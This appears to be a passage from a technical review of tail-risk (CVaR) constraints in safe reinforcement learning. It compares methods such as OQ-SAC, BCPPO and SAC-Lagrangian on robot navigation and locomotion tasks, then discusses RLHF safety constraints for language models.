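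PointPush1 has clearer examples of a hidden tail. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76 there. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's variant of ORAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so practically all its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. But both policies earned about zero reward, and CPO earned little on PointGoal1. No policy in these navigation results combined high reward with a mean cost within budget.

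Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- A critic predicted whether a violation lay ahead, and the agent pursued reward only where it expected none (13 runs).
- The agent observed how much of its budget was left and received a penalty once it had overspent, as in Sauté RL (4 runs).
- The multiplier responded to the tail of recent episode costs, while the critic still predicted mean cost (12 runs).
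- A quantile critic estimated CVaR for each action, and the multiplier again followed recent episodes (9 runs).

All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, reward fell towards zero, while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. In the multiplier methods, only settings with almost no penalty kept high reward, and the mean cost in those settings was far over budget. On PointButton1, the two multiplier methods tested had almost no reward and a CVaR of 200 to 420.

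Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may occupy places the robot has to pass through, which makes it hard to penalize dangerous behavior without penalizing the task. That could explain the lost reward, but a robot that gives up on the task should also be able to avoid hazards. The robot may instead stop inside a hazard, where it earns no reward and incurs a cost at every step. In their plots of individual episodes, the highest-cost navigation episodes accumulate violations over long stretches, which is consistent with this explanation.

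Tail constraints may still work in navigation despite this failure. ORAC had a CVaR of 10.0 at α = 0.25 on a modified PointGoal1 with the same budget per step, and kept most of its reward. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 could therefore be at most 2.5 times the budget, whereas Tetteh and Fleming's stronger constraints left it at more than five times the budget. The ORAC experiments used 5 million training steps, compared with 1 million for OQ-SAC, and each step covered more simulated time. Either difference could have affected the results, and nobody has yet run both methods under the same conditions.

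### Success with running robots

Tail control was much easier with running robots. Each entry below gives average reward, then CVaR at α = 0.1, with the same budget of 25:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
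| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

Tetteh and Fleming count a method as safe on a task only if every training run is within budget. OQ-SAC passed on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant but failed on Walker2d, where one of its five runs exceeded the budget with a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian passed on Ant and Walker2d, WCSAC passed on HalfCheetah and Ant, and PPO-Lagrangian passed on none. OQ-SAC had an advantage over WCSAC because its fixed multiplier was chosen for each task (between 20 and 30), while WCSAC used 5 throughout.

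Implementation may matter as much as the type of constraint. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on HalfCheetah was 308 in these experiments, but *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports a mean cost of 7 for the same method, task and budget, with a reward of 2,777. A tail method that beats the first implementation might not beat the second.

The ablations suggest that OQ-SAC did not need its tail estimate. One variant kept the quantile critic but averaged all its quantiles, so the policy update penalized mean cost. Another kept the CVaR penalty but removed the optimistic exploration. Both were safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, the mean-cost variant scored 1,246 with a CVaR of 0.5, compared with 877 and 1.0 for the full method. All the variants kept the task-specific multiplier, which may have been the important component.

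This is less surprising given that OQ-SAC's mean cost was between 0 and 2.4 on these four tasks. A mean cost of αd, here 2.5, is enough to keep CVaR within 25, so any penalty strong enough to keep the robots almost entirely under the speed limit would also have satisfied the CVaR constraint. These tasks are therefore a weak test of whether an algorithm can reduce rare high costs while allowing ordinary ones.

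A simpler alternative is to lower the expected-cost budget of a standard method. Tetteh and Fleming tried budgets of 25, 10 and 5, with one training run each, and still required CVaR to be within 25. On Hopper, a budget of 5 produced safe policies with rewards of 1,000 for SAC-Lagrangian and 1,319 for PPO-Lagrangian, both higher than OQ-SAC's average. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian with a budget of 10 was safe but earned only 1,693, and PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe at all three budgets. The approach can therefore work, but single runs are too few to estimate how often.

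### When is the tail controllable?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of its Walker2d episodes, with high reward in both environments. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and high in reward.

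This proposal mostly restates the result. If CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25, VaR is too, so at least 90% of episodes must be within budget. Any policy that combines a safe tail with high average reward will therefore have many safe episodes, and these will usually have high reward. The proposal would be more useful if the frequency of such episodes under an ordinary policy predicted whether tail training would succeed. Tetteh and Fleming present it as an observed association, not as a necessary or sufficient condition.

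They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using one training run for each setting and the same multiplier throughout:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail generally got heavier with more hazards, except in the run with two hazards. In that run, 94% of episodes were within budget but CVaR was more than four times the budget, which shows that the severity of violations matters as well as their frequency. None of the settings was safe, but with one hazard CVaR was only 16 over budget and reward was high, so a larger multiplier might have been enough to meet the budget. Keeping the multiplier fixed makes the settings comparable, but doesn't show whether the tail could have been controlled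 in any of them.

Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so they cannot separate the effect of the cost distribution from the effects of other differences between the two domains. Most results also come from three training runs, and each CVaR estimate is based on ten episodes. They did not test tasks with several constraints or robots that learn from images.

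### A comparison with artificial rare costs

*BCPPO*, from August 2026, compares seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs for each combination (175 in all). To produce rare high-cost events, it replaces the tasks' own costs with a small cost for large actions and a sudden extra cost when the norm of the robot's vector of sensor readings exceeds a threshold. Each policy ran for 20 test episodes, so CVaR at α = 0.05 is the cost of the worst episode, which the paper measures per step.

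The method that the paper introduces, also called BCPPO, constrains mean cost. It trains five cost critics and adds a penalty for actions on which they disagree. Three of the comparison methods target the tail directly: the Gaussian version of WCSAC, CPPO, which puts extra weight on the costliest episodes, and QR PPO, which uses a quantile cost critic. The entries below give reward, then the cost of the worst episode, averaged over training runs:

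| Method | Goal1 | Button1 | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCPPO | 17.4 / 0.17 | 15.3 / 0.25 | 1,287 / 0.16 |
| CPPO | 17.1 / 0.05 | 14.2 / 0.28 | 910 / 0.07 |
| QR PPO | 10.0 / 0.35 | 18.6 / 0.42 | 797 / 0.12 |
| WCSAC | 0.0 / 0.01 | −4.8 / 1.38 | −195 / 4.44 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 / 2.01 | 14.8 / 1.35 | 3,943 / 0.54 |
| CPO | 25.1 / 1.70 | 20.4 / 1.46 | 4,574 / 0.75 |

On the two navigation tasks, CPPO's reward was almost as high as PPO-Lagrangian's, and its worst-case cost was far lower. On Ant, its reward was less than a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's. Tetteh and Fleming found the opposite pattern, with navigation the harder case, so the cost function may matter more than the type of robot.

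CPPO controlled cost more strictly overall, so its lower tail costs do not show that it targeted the tail successfully. On Goal1, its worst-episode cost was 38 times lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, but its mean cost was about 70 times lower. The paper notes that it did not retune the standard methods for the new cost, and a stricter PPO-Lagrangian might have come closer to CPPO's results.

Across all 175 runs, 18 final policies kept their mean cost within the budget but exceeded the budget in the tail. This result was uncommon even though the cost was designed to produce it. The true number may be higher because twenty test episodes can miss rare events.

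No comparison method had both a higher average reward and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. But only three of the 30 comparisons had 95% intervals that favored BCPPO on both measures. It is also unclear how much the penalty for disagreement between critics contributed. The penalty acts only when the multiplier for mean cost is positive, which happened in 0.1% of recorded updates on Ant.

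### A walking robot in unfamiliar conditions

Tail constraints can also protect against conditions that differ from training. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (October 2025), Zeng and Dixit trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands. They constrained the CVaR of the robot's reward and used no separate safety cost. Training used 2,048 simulated robots on flat ground, with random variation in joint strength and sensor noise, and took about 15 minutes.

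Zeng and Dixit changed the CVaR limit at each update, setting it to 70% of its previous value plus 30% of the current VaR. Because low reward is the bad outcome here, CVaR can't be higher than VaR. Once training settles, the policy therefore still falls short of the limit unless its worst returns are all equal. The constraint is a permanent incentive to improve the tail, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

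At α = 0.25, over ten training runs, the method learned more slowly than ordinary PPO at first but reached a similar average reward by the end. Zeng and Dixit then tested their policies in eight simulated settings not seen in training, with changes to the robot's dynamics, contacts, sensor noise and terrain. They report nearly twice the average and tail reward of PPO in these settings. This is the most favorable trade-off among these studies, because the method lost little reward in familiar conditions and performed better in unfamiliar ones. However, the reward was for following commands, which measures safety only indirectly.

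They also trained policies at several values of α and let the robot choose among them. It tried each policy once, then repeatedly picked the one with the highest optimistic estimate of average reward given the results so far. On a real Unitree Go2 robot, this found the best policy for an unfamiliar terrain within two minutes. But because the selection rule maximises average reward, it can select a policy with worse tail performance. The robot also has to try unsuitable policies to rule them out, which could be a problem if a single fall does serious damage.

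### Language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trained on human preferences scores each response. An episode is one prompt and one response. Its cost varies because prompts differ and because the model can answer the same prompt in different ways. A tail constraint can cover either source of randomness or both.

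*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) limits the expected cost, averaged over prompts and responses. It trains a separate cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the mean cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53% to about 2.5% on the evaluation prompts.

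Negative costs make the limit on the mean weaker than it is in robotics. If nine prompts get very harmless responses with a cost of −2 each and a tenth gets a seriously harmful response with a cost of 15, the mean is −0.3, which satisfies a limit of zero. Markov's inequality would limit how often high costs occur if all costs were nonnegative, but it doesn't apply here.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) address this in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They require the mean cost for each prompt to be at most zero, and penalize only the amount by which a prompt exceeds that limit. In the example, the tenth prompt's excess cost is now penalized in full. They report that this produces safer models than methods that average over prompts. But the constraint still averages over the responses to each prompt. If nineteen out of twenty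 responses to a prompt have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 15, the mean is −0.2, so the prompt satisfies the constraint even though 5% of its responses are harmful.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) maximises the CVaR of reward over prompts and responses together, with no separate cost constraint. Training starts with all the responses in each batch and gradually narrows to those with the lowest reward, as Greenberg and colleagues proposed to avoid blindness to success. In tests on generating positive film reviews and non-toxic text, the method improved results on the prompts most likely to produce bad output. Because the tail is taken over all prompts together, difficult prompts can fill most of it, leaving little weight for rare bad responses to ordinary prompts.

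Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) account for uncertainty from limited data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method trains a model under a pessimistic cost limit, then accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on its mean cost, computed from separate data, is low enough. The confidence level limits the probability of accepting a model whose true mean cost is too high. The mean is taken over both prompts and responses, so an accepted model can still have a heavy tail of costs over either.

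None of these four methods limits the probability of a harmful response for each prompt. This matters when someone can send the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, a user who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.
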